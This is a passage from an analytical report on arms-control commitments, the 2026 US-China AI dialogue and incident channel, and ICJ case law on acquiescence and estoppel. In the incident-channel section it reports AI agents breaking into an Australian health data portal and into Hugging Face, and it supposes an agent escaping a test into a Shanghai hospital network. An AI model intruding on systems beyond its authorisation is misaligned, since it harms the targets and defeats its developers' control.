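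The United States published its own totals, but Russia did not. *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*, from HSToday, gives the American totals as 662 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,419 warheads. Publishing them gave the United States no new right to Russia's figures. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. But they concluded "with high confidence" that it had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

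The parties had already used the treaty's single extension. On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year after expiry if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* reports that the State Department's Christopher Yeaw, asked later about a "gentlemen's agreement", said he knew of none and that the decision was still the President's.

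Russia changed how it described its position within a week. On the day the treaty expired, its foreign ministry said the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" connected with the treaty. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that the moratorium Putin had announced still applied, "but only as long as the United States doesn't exceed the said limits", as translated in Internazionale's *Russia says it won't breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026). The Moscow Times (2026) described this as backtracking. A government that can drop and restore a limit so quickly is treating it as policy. Putin had asked for a matching American commitment and never received one.

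DiNanno gave the American reasons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February. New START left out Russia's tactical weapons and its newer systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and it covered no Chinese weapons. He argued that China had used the period of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal and would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He described the expiry as "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint". Weaver (2026) also cites distrust of Russia, which by the count in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* has violated at least nine arms control agreements since Putin became president.

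Neither side is known to have exceeded the old limits in the first six months. The newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published in August, cites Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. He said that open sources contained no sign that the United States had gone above 1,550 deployed warheads, but much evidence that it was preparing to expand its forces in coming years. A source in the Russian foreign ministry told the newspaper that the two governments had no contact on the subject. On 20 October the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that he did not see the conditions needed to resume the dialogue, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). Either country could put more warheads on missiles it already has, and without inspections the other might be slow to notice.

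### Test moratoria and the limits of Article 18

Washington and Moscow had at least negotiated the limits in their arrangements. Some states are entirely outside the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Three of them, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory.

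The interim duty under Article 18 covers the signatories. Exploding a nuclear weapon would very probably defeat the object of a treaty whose main purpose is to stop such explosions. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join, and it is debatable whether the United States has done so. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification, but it did not withdraw the signature. Article 18 also covers states that have ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided its entry into force is not "unduly delayed". After thirty years, a ratifying state that wanted to test could argue that the treaty has been unduly delayed.

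Article 18 places no such duty on India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed. The rule protects the other signatories, who may reasonably expect a government that has signed not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A government that never signed has created no such expectation, and India said in 1996 that it would not sign. Extending Article 18 to non-signatories would also conflict with the Convention's requirement that outsiders consent to be bound.

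India and Pakistan nevertheless declared moratoria after testing weapons in May 1998. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999, each undertook to continue its moratorium unless extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether that exception applies, which makes the undertaking hard to enforce. North Korea announced a halt to nuclear testing in 2018 and declared in January 2020 that it no longer felt bound by it, though it did not then resume testing. Such reservations also weaken the argument that a ban on testing has become customary international law, because some of the states that matter most insist that they are free to resume, even though many states refrain from testing.

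In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, exempted India from its usual restrictions on nuclear trade, citing India's moratorium on nuclear testing as one reason. The group recognised an outsider's restraint without making it a treaty obligation, but India would risk losing imports of reactor fuel if it tested again.

The moratoria came under strain in 2025. In October Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on possible Russian tests. In February 2026 DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated those countries' moratoria. He alleged that Russia had carried out tests with a small nuclear yield, and that China had conducted a secret explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffled the seismic signal. China's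 ambassador did not address the charge directly but rejected what he called false narratives about a Chinese nuclear threat, Japan Today reported. The War Zone reported in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* that it was still unclear what Trump's order meant in practice.

The allegation concerns explosions of the size that is hardest to check. Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere. DiNanno spoke of Chinese preparations for smaller tests, in the hundreds of tons. A large test is impossible to hide, but for a very small one other governments depend on intelligence that the accuser may not publish. They may also disagree about whether a moratorium covers such a small test, because a government that declares a moratorium on its own can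 leave the term "test" undefined.

### The three-power declaration of November 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. In the last of its four points, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the first phrase in 1985, and the five permanent members of the Security Council had repeated it in 2022, but the promise of a three-way dialogue was new.

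The leaders set no date for the dialogue and no limit on any weapon. At a press conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and added that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* in The Korea Times. The remark is weak legal evidence, because Reuters paraphrased it and an obligation can be binding even if nobody enforces it. But the declaration's general wording also suggests that it isn't binding, and it is almost certainly an informal accord.

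China has still not accepted any limit on its arsenal and argues that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The leaders did not mention AI in the declaration, though Trump said he and Xi had discussed it separately.

### Visible conduct and common interests

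These arrangements may have lasted so long because each side could watch the other and respond. Lavrov relied on this when he told parliament that Russia would "closely monitor" American conduct, as TribLive's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports. Both governments knew in advance that if the United States added warheads, Russia could too, and a court would add little to that threat. The disputes also fit this explanation, because they concerned missile design, stored tactical warheads and very small explosions, all of which are hard to observe by satellite.

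The other explanation is that governments kept limits only while it suited them. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives support it, since both sides scrapped thousands of weapons that the other could not count because they feared losing control of them and had little further use for many of them. Cost mattered too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that Russia and the United States had both planned their new forces assuming that neither would exceed the New START limits, so staying within them required no change of plan. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst, told Kommersant that limits could free Russian money for conventional forces.

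Common interests explain the end of the limits better than visibility does. In 1986 the United States could see the Soviet launchers as well as it had in 1977, and it abandoned the limits anyway. In 2026 its main reason was the growth of China's arsenal, which Russian restraint could not have offset. An outsider can therefore cause the end of a limit that never applied to it. Visibility seems to have mattered more while the limits lasted, because it allowed two suspicious governments to keep believing that restraint was mutual, but it cannot have been enough by itself. Reciprocity can also drive numbers up. In the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, Kimball expects more American weapons to prompt Russian and Chinese countermeasures.

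AI developers face the same rivalry. A government or company that slows down fears a competitor will use the time to overtake it, and is more willing to stop if the competitor stops too. A third developer outside the agreement could weaken it, as China's nuclear build-up weakened the case for New START.

But AI has no equivalent of the 1,550-warhead limit. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither shows whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers. Unlike submarines, finished models can be copied, and better techniques can produce a stronger system from the same number of chips. Rivals could count chips or agree to inspections, though inspectors would need access to facilities that companies guard closely.

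AI developers may also get less warning of what their rivals are building. A new missile submarine takes years to build, so a rival that sees one under construction has time to respond. A developer can train a model in months, and others may learn of it only at release. Without inspections, a mutual promise to limit training would therefore be closer to the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, in which each government had to take the other's word, than to SALT.

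## The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have not publicly promised each other any limit on how they train or release AI models. Their leaders affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The channel resembles the warning arrangement between A and B in the earlier example, but it has no 72-hour deadline. Each government publishes its own account of what the leaders agreed, and the accounts do not always match.

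### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In separate accounts, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry reported in almost the same words that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

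Washington had already announced this as its own policy in 2022. China had apparently made no such statement before, so the sentence was more of a concession for Beijing. But affirming a need does not commit a leader to any particular action. For example, the sentence does not specify whether software may recommend a launch as long as a person gives the final order.

The sentence is too vague to pass the courts' test for a binding promise. A judge would also ask why the two presidents, if they wanted a legal duty, did not sign an agreement when they met. The 2024 statements are therefore political commitments, and they are hard to check because satellites cannot photograph the software in a command centre.

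### The agreement of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The White House published a fact sheet on the Washington visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries "established" a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

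Beijing's version is nearly the same. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

The two governments differ over what to call artificial intelligence. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. When reporters asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own writing. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes that China neither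 confirmed nor denied what Trump had written about Xi.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports. The White House had not mentioned this.

Both governments use the word "agreed" for the dialogue and the channel, so an agreement clearly exists, though it is almost certainly informal. The governments published no signed text, no clause on entry into force and no procedure for disputes. According to the Chinese release, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. A memorandum need not be binding either, but the governments announced no signed document for AI.

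### What American and Chinese officials said in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel in talks before the September summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but this was a forecast and did not commit the United States to the exchange.

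In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely to address AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. He said he and Xi both favoured minimal guardrails and admitted they had not discussed definitions.

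Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific on television that day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. Xi's published remarks on human control were general and did not mention military operations.

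The exchange due in November may not have taken place. The Korea Times suggested in September that by the exchange the White House meant the Shenzhen summit itself, where the two presidents did discuss AI. If so, the summit met the American deadline. But Beijing had promised a "round" of the dialogue, which sounds more like a session between officials, and neither government had publicly reported one by 21 November.

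There was also no public sign that the channel was working. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If no talks took place in November, each side could complain or lose interest, but neither would have a legal claim.

### The two accounts compared

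| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both leaders affirmed the need for it. | The same. | A political commitment by each government. |
| Dialogue on AI | The two countries established it, with an exchange due by November 2026. | The two countries agreed to establish it, with a round due in November. | An informal accord. |
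| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to set it up. Bessent added that it is for prompt warnings of serious incidents. | The two countries agreed to set it up. | An informal accord to open a channel, without a stated duty to send any particular warning. |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it. | China respects the American choice. | An acknowledgement by Beijing. |
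| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it. | No known counterpart. | An American expectation. |
| Joint prevention of misuse | No known counterpart. | Wang says the leaders agreed on it. | A political commitment, on China's word alone. |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it. | Xi called for human control of AI in general. | A political commitment, on America's word alone. |
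| "Joint guardrails" | Trump says the leaders agreed to set some. | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks. | An American report of a plan without content. |

None of these statements is a binding unilateral declaration. The closest is probably the one on military operations, because it at least identifies something a government would not do. But Bessent was reporting an understanding between two leaders and did not say the United States was taking on a legal obligation. "Major" is also undefined, and a person could be "involved" by approving a whole campaign that software then carries out.

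### Whether Trump's account can bind China

Trump can commit the United States, but he has no authority to speak for China. If even a formal declaration could bind another state without its acceptance, any president could impose obligations on a rival just by announcing them.

Xi may have agreed to guardrails in the meeting, and two heads of state could bind their countries orally if they meant to. China's duty would then come from Xi's words, and Trump's remarks would only be evidence of what Xi said.

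Trump's statements that China shares his position would be weak evidence that it does. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice gave particular weight to officials' statements that went against their own government's interests, and a president's claim that his rival agrees with him serves his own. Trump also described China's position before he could have heard it at the September summit, writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi then spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. His remark does not quite contradict Trump's, since a government can want human control and still oppose new rules, but it does not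 endorse Trump's position either.

Beijing has not publicly disputed Trump's statement about guardrails, but the circumstances hardly called for an objection. Trump did not claim that China owed the United States anything, and he gave no terms that China could have rejected. He was also speaking loosely at a press conference, and a foreign ministry cannot be expected to correct every such remark by another government.

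China had published its own account of the Shenzhen meeting, which included Xi's call for coordination. The state-run Global Times reported a weaker version of Trump's remark, writing in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that he had said the two countries "could work together" on safeguards. Even a state-controlled newspaper does not accept a foreign president's words on the government's behalf by reporting them.

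China's silence would become riskier if the United States put the claim in a form that called for a reply. Suppose the State Department sent China a note listing three guardrails as agreed, and the United States then relaxed its own precautions because it expected China to observe them. If China received the note, knew that the United States had relaxed its precautions and said nothing for several years, the United States could begin to argue acquiescence or estoppel. China could prevent this with a short reply, and its answer about "super intelligence" shows that such a reply can easily avoid both a quarrel and an admission.

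### What the arrangement asks of outsiders

The September texts contain no requests or commitments to other governments. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Under the arrangement, the United States would not have to warn Australia of such a breach, and Australia could not demand access to the channel. Australia would have to rely on its own law, its alliance with the United States and the general duties that states owe each other.

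Companies in the two countries have no duties under the arrangement either. Neither OpenAI nor any Chinese developer is a participant. But companies run most of the systems that might cause an incident, and each government can tell the other only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its large AI developers disclose serious incidents. After that, the two would need a shared threshold for alerts and technical staff to handle them.

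Tracing a single warning shows why domestic rules are needed. Suppose an agent built by a Californian company escapes from a test and enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai. The company must first notice, and then tell an American agency. Without a duty to report, it may tell no one, since a report could expose it to lawsuits and might reveal details of its model to a foreign government. If it does report the incident, officials must decide whether it is serious enough to pass on, and they need to know whom to contact in Beijing.

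Even a cooperative company may be slow to find out that its own agents caused an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been in China, the US government could not have learned the cause from OpenAI before 20 July.

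Existing rules fit the channel poorly. A California law of 2025 generally gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office. China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents have much shorter deadlines, but they mainly concern failures and intrusions in an operator's own network. A Chinese company whose agent had broken into somebody else's network might not think the rules applied.

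The threshold for notification is just as unsettled. Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction matters because a government has reason to warn a rival about an accident but is unlikely to announce its own attack.

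### How much the channel could change

A channel could be useful even though neither government has a legal duty to use it. An intrusion by an AI agent may look like an attack by a foreign state, and the victim may retaliate before anyone has established what happened. Both governments benefit if Washington can quickly tell Beijing that the agent escaped from an American company and that engineers are shutting it down. The sender wants to avoid retaliation, so it has a reason to call whether or not it has promised to.

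The arrangement also gives a role to officials below the presidents. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Triolo thought an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise, provided the governments protect the sensitive information shared through it.

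A warning could also have legal consequences that the informal accord lacks. Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case because the Court found that it must have known of the mines. If China used the communication channel to tell the United States that an American system was attacking Chinese hospitals, the United States could no longer say that it did not know, and any existing duty to take reasonable care would be easier to invoke. The two governments may have thought of this, and it gives them a reason to keep their messages vague.

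The sceptics can point out that the governments have settled little. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Older crisis lines also suggest that a working connection is not enough. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008.

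The dialogue has not softened the competition either. Trump said after the September summit that he would put no brakes on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 16 November, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing protested. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes deeper cooperation harder. McGuire still saw some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

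The sceptics are right that the arrangement restrains neither country's AI programme, but an incident channel was never likely to do that. Its value lies in handling accidents that both governments want to contain, where even a thinly staffed channel is better than none. It will be much less reliable when a warning would reveal a secret weapon or a valuable model, because the government with the information can keep quiet without breaking any promise.

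## Conduct and silence as acceptance: West Germany in 1969 and Thailand in 1962

A government can sometimes accept an obligation through its conduct, or by saying nothing when it should have objected, though China's silence about Trump's "joint guardrails" probably commits it to nothing. In 1969 Denmark and the Netherlands argued before the International Court of Justice that West Germany had accepted a treaty rule through its conduct without ratifying the treaty, and the court rejected the argument. In 1962 the court had held Thailand to a border on a map that Thailand had not questioned for fifty years.

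### West Germany and the equidistance rule

The continental shelf is the shallow seabed off a coast, where the coastal state has exclusive rights to exploit natural resources. Under Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, neighbouring states should first try to agree on the boundary between their shelves. If they cannot, and no special circumstances justify another line, the boundary is the equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts.

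An equidistance line is easy to draw, but it disadvantages a country whose coast curves inwards. West Germany's North Sea coast lies between those of Denmark and the Netherlands and makes nearly a right-angled bend. Equidistance lines from its two ends meet before the middle of the North Sea, so West Germany would have received only a triangle of seabed. According to the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)* (1969), the distortion grows with distance, so that a deviation of 5 kilometres close to the coast becomes one of over 30 kilometres further out.

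The three countries had settled short stretches of boundary near the shore in 1964 and 1965 but could not agree on the rest, and they asked the Court which rules applied. Denmark and the Netherlands had ratified the Convention. West Germany had signed but not ratified, so the other two conceded that the Convention did not bind it as a treaty. They argued that it had nevertheless accepted Article 6 by its conduct:

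- It had not formally objected to Article 6 at the Geneva conference, and it had signed without a reservation to it.
- It had once announced that it intended to ratify.
- It had cited parts of the Convention when it publicly claimed its own shelf rights.
- Its negotiators had signed a joint minute with the Dutch in 1964 that referred to Article 6.

### Why the Court would not presume acceptance

The International Court of Justice held that only a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could bind West Germany to the Convention without ratification. The judges asked why West Germany had not simply ratified the Convention if it had really meant to accept its rules. West Germany had helped to draft the text, which set out how states were to consent, and had been free to follow that procedure at any time. In the Court's view, judges should not lightly presume that a state which has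 not completed the formalities has become bound in some other way.

The judges also reasoned that if West Germany had claimed rights under the Convention because it had behaved like a party, the others would have told it to ratify first. It would be odd if the same behaviour were enough to give it duties. If West Germany had ratified, it could also have entered a reservation to Article 6, so the Danish and Dutch argument would have bound it more tightly as an outsider than it needed to be bound as a party.

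The evidence of acceptance was weak in any case. The 1964 minute referred only to the sentences of Article 6 about boundaries fixed by agreement. A state can also claim a shelf without accepting a particular method of dividing it. At most, West Germany's statements suggested that it had not specifically opposed equidistance before it understood the method's effect in the North Sea. In March 1966, Denmark and the Netherlands agreed to divide between them the seabed beyond the supposed German triangle. Within two months, West Germany told them that their agreement could not affect its own boundaries.

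In the Court's view, the argument could have succeeded only through estoppel. Denmark and the Netherlands would have had to show that West Germany had clearly and consistently accepted the Convention's rules, and that they had relied on this and been harmed as a result. Reliance and harm are required because estoppel exists to protect a state that has acted on another's word. If Denmark had given up a claim elsewhere because of a German assurance, for example, a German change of mind would have left it worse off. Merely expecting West Germany to ratify, without acting on that expectation, would not have been enough. The Court found no evidence of such reliance.

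By the same reasoning, a government that helps to draft an AI treaty, signs it, praises it and promises to ratify it would have an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but its praise would not bind it to the treaty's other duties.

### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that equidistance was customary law and therefore bound West Germany whether or not it had accepted the Convention. The judges did not agree that the method followed from the idea of a continental shelf. The experts who recommended it in the 1950s were probably thinking of mapmakers' convenience.

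The 1958 conference had not turned an emerging custom into settled law either. The International Law Commission had proposed the rule with considerable hesitation. States could also enter reservations to Article 6, but not to the three articles that the drafters thought reflected custom. A state cannot normally exempt itself from a customary rule at will, so the right to make reservations suggested that Article 6 was only a treaty rule.

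Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that a custom had developed since 1958. The International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders in this way, but said that judges should not lightly conclude that it has. The Court considered four things in deciding whether this had happened.

| Condition | What the Court looked for | Why equidistance fell short |
|---|---|---|
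| Norm-creating character | A provision that could form the basis of a general rule of law. | Article 6 put agreement before equidistance, left "special circumstances" unclear and allowed reservations. |
| Participation in the treaty | Widespread and representative membership, including states whose interests the rule specially affects. | There were 39 ratifications and accessions, which the judges thought respectable but hardly sufficient. |
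| Practice | Extensive and virtually uniform conduct, including that of specially affected states. It need not last long. | The Convention had been in force for less than five years. The judges had some fifteen examples, almost all of them between facing coasts and not between neighbours on the same coast. |
| *Opinio juris* | A belief that the law requires the conduct. | Nothing showed that states had used equidistance because they felt legally obliged to. |

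The judges suggested that very wide participation might be enough by itself, even after a short time, if the specially affected states had joined. For a rule about testing advanced AI models, these would presumably include the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. A hundred governments without such developers would find it hard to create the rule without those two countries. But countries exposed to AI incidents could argue that the rule specially affects them too, and the judgment does not define "specially affected".

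*Opinio juris* was the hardest condition to meet. More than half of the states that had used equidistance were or soon became parties to the Convention, so they were presumably just applying it. The others may have used the method because it was convenient. The Court compared this with diplomatic ceremonial, which governments follow almost without exception out of courtesy or tradition, not because they think the law requires it. The Court would have reached the same conclusion even with many more examples.

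This reasoning makes it harder to prove a custom from a popular treaty, because as more states join, fewer outsiders remain whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently. Participants in an informal accord have no treaty duty, so a court could not dismiss their conduct as the performance of one. But any disclaimer in the accord still counts against *opinio juris*, so a state that claims a custom would need to show that the participants later came to regard the same conduct as legally required.

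The Court also rejected West Germany's claim to a share of the seabed in proportion to the length of its coast. It held that the three countries had to negotiate seriously and reach an equitable result, under rules that applied to all of them. So West Germany still had legal duties towards its neighbours, even though it was not bound by the Convention's boundary rule.

### Thailand's silence about a map

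Preah Vihear is an ancient temple on a high promontory between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, made a border treaty with France, which ran Cambodia's foreign relations. In the mountains around the temple, the border was to follow the watershed, the line that separates two river basins, and a joint commission was to fix its exact course. Siam lacked the means to make the maps and asked French officers to do it. The officers finished in 1907, and their map of the area put the temple in Cambodia.

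The commission never approved this map, because it had stopped work some months earlier. In the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962), the judges accepted that the map was not binding when it was made. They based their decision on how Siam treated it afterwards.

In 1908 the Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies of each for provincial governors. Nobody objected to the border. When Damrong visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him there with the French flag flying, and Siam did not protest. Thailand's own survey of 1934–35 found that the border on the map diverged from the watershed, yet in 1937 its survey department produced another map with the temple in Cambodia.

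Thailand had a particularly good opportunity to object in 1947, when an international conciliation commission reviewed its border with French Indochina. Thailand complained about many other stretches but not about Preah Vihear. After hearing that Thai keepers were at the temple, France sent four diplomatic notes in 1949 and 1950, and Thailand answered none of them. Thailand first questioned the map in 1958, in talks with Cambodia, which had become independent five years earlier.

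The Court awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. It held that Siam should have reacted within a reasonable period if it disagreed with the maps delivered to it, and that by not reacting it had acquiesced. It quoted a Latin maxim that a person who stays silent is taken to consent if he ought to have spoken and was able to.

Thailand offered several explanations, which help to show what a silent government can and cannot plead:

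- It claimed that only minor officials had seen the maps. The judges found that the foreign and interior ministers had seen them too, and added that a government which leaves such maps to junior staff does so at its own risk.
- It claimed to have accepted the map by mistake. But a state cannot rely on a mistake that it could have avoided or that the circumstances should have alerted it to, and the map plainly marked the temple on the Cambodian side.
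- It claimed that it had no need to object because its own officials were running the area. The judges thought that the acts of mostly local authorities could not outweigh the consistent attitude of the central government.

The judges added that even if Siam's acceptance in 1908 were doubtful, Thailand's later conduct prevented it from denying that acceptance. Thailand had enjoyed the benefits of the 1904 treaty, including a stable border, for fifty years, and France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance of the map. This reasoning is close to estoppel, though the judges did not identify any particular loss that France or Cambodia suffered.

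Silence counts as consent only if the state knew of the claim or had clear notice of it, the circumstances called for a reaction, and the state had a reasonable time to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when another government claims a state's territory. The International Court of Justice set no minimum period for a response. It dated Siam's acceptance to 1908–09, so the later decades of silence confirmed a consent that the court thought Siam had given within about a year.

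### Chile's silence and the 2018 conclusions

Bolivia tried to rely on Chile's silence in the case about Bolivia's access to the Pacific, in which the Court also refused to treat Chile's offers to negotiate as binding promises. In a 1979 statement, Bolivia had listed the agreements on negotiation that it considered in force. When it signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1984, it referred to negotiations on restoring its access to the sea. Bolivia argued that Chile should have objected.

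The International Court of Justice repeated in *Obligation to negotiate access* (2018) that silence can amount to consent "only if the conduct of the other State calls for a response". It found that nothing Bolivia had said called for a response from Chile. Bolivia's 1984 statement, for instance, did not allege that Chile had a duty to negotiate. A state therefore cannot create a duty for its neighbour just by mentioning a subject in an international forum and getting no reply.

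Bolivia's estoppel argument also failed, because Chile's offers did not indicate an obligation and Bolivia had not shown that it relied on them to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. Bolivia tried to avoid having to prove reliance by invoking "legitimate expectations", which arbitrators use in disputes between foreign investors and governments. The Court replied that those arbitrators were applying clauses in investment treaties and that general international law contains no such principle.

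Two more of Bolivia's arguments could easily come up again in disputes about AI. The first was that Chile had joined the consensus on some Organization of American States resolutions urging the two countries to negotiate. The International Court of Justice held that Chile had not accepted a legal duty by doing so, since the resolutions were not binding. A government that joins the consensus on a non-binding UN resolution about AI is in much the same position. Bolivia also argued that a century of exchanges could have a cumulative effect even if none of them was binding. The court answered that combining legal grounds does not help if each one fails on its own.

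Silence can also be evidence that a general rule exists. Under conclusion 10 of the UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law (*opinio juris*), but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. These conditions resemble those for acquiescence, but acquiescence binds a state towards the state making the claim, whereas the silence of many states may help to prove a rule for all of them.

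Portugal urged extreme caution because the conclusion could burden states that lack the means to react. This worry is serious for AI, since few governments have staff who can follow how other countries test models, and a government that has never heard of a practice has no view on whether the law requires it. The condition that states must have been in a position to react partly addresses this, but a court would still have to decide how much a poorly staffed ministry should have noticed.

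### Whether the two rulings conflict

The rulings of 1962 and 1969 can look inconsistent. West Germany signed the Convention, announced that it would ratify it and cited it in support of its own claims, yet the Court held that West Germany had not accepted it. Thailand seems to have lost its claim to a temple mainly because it stayed silent.

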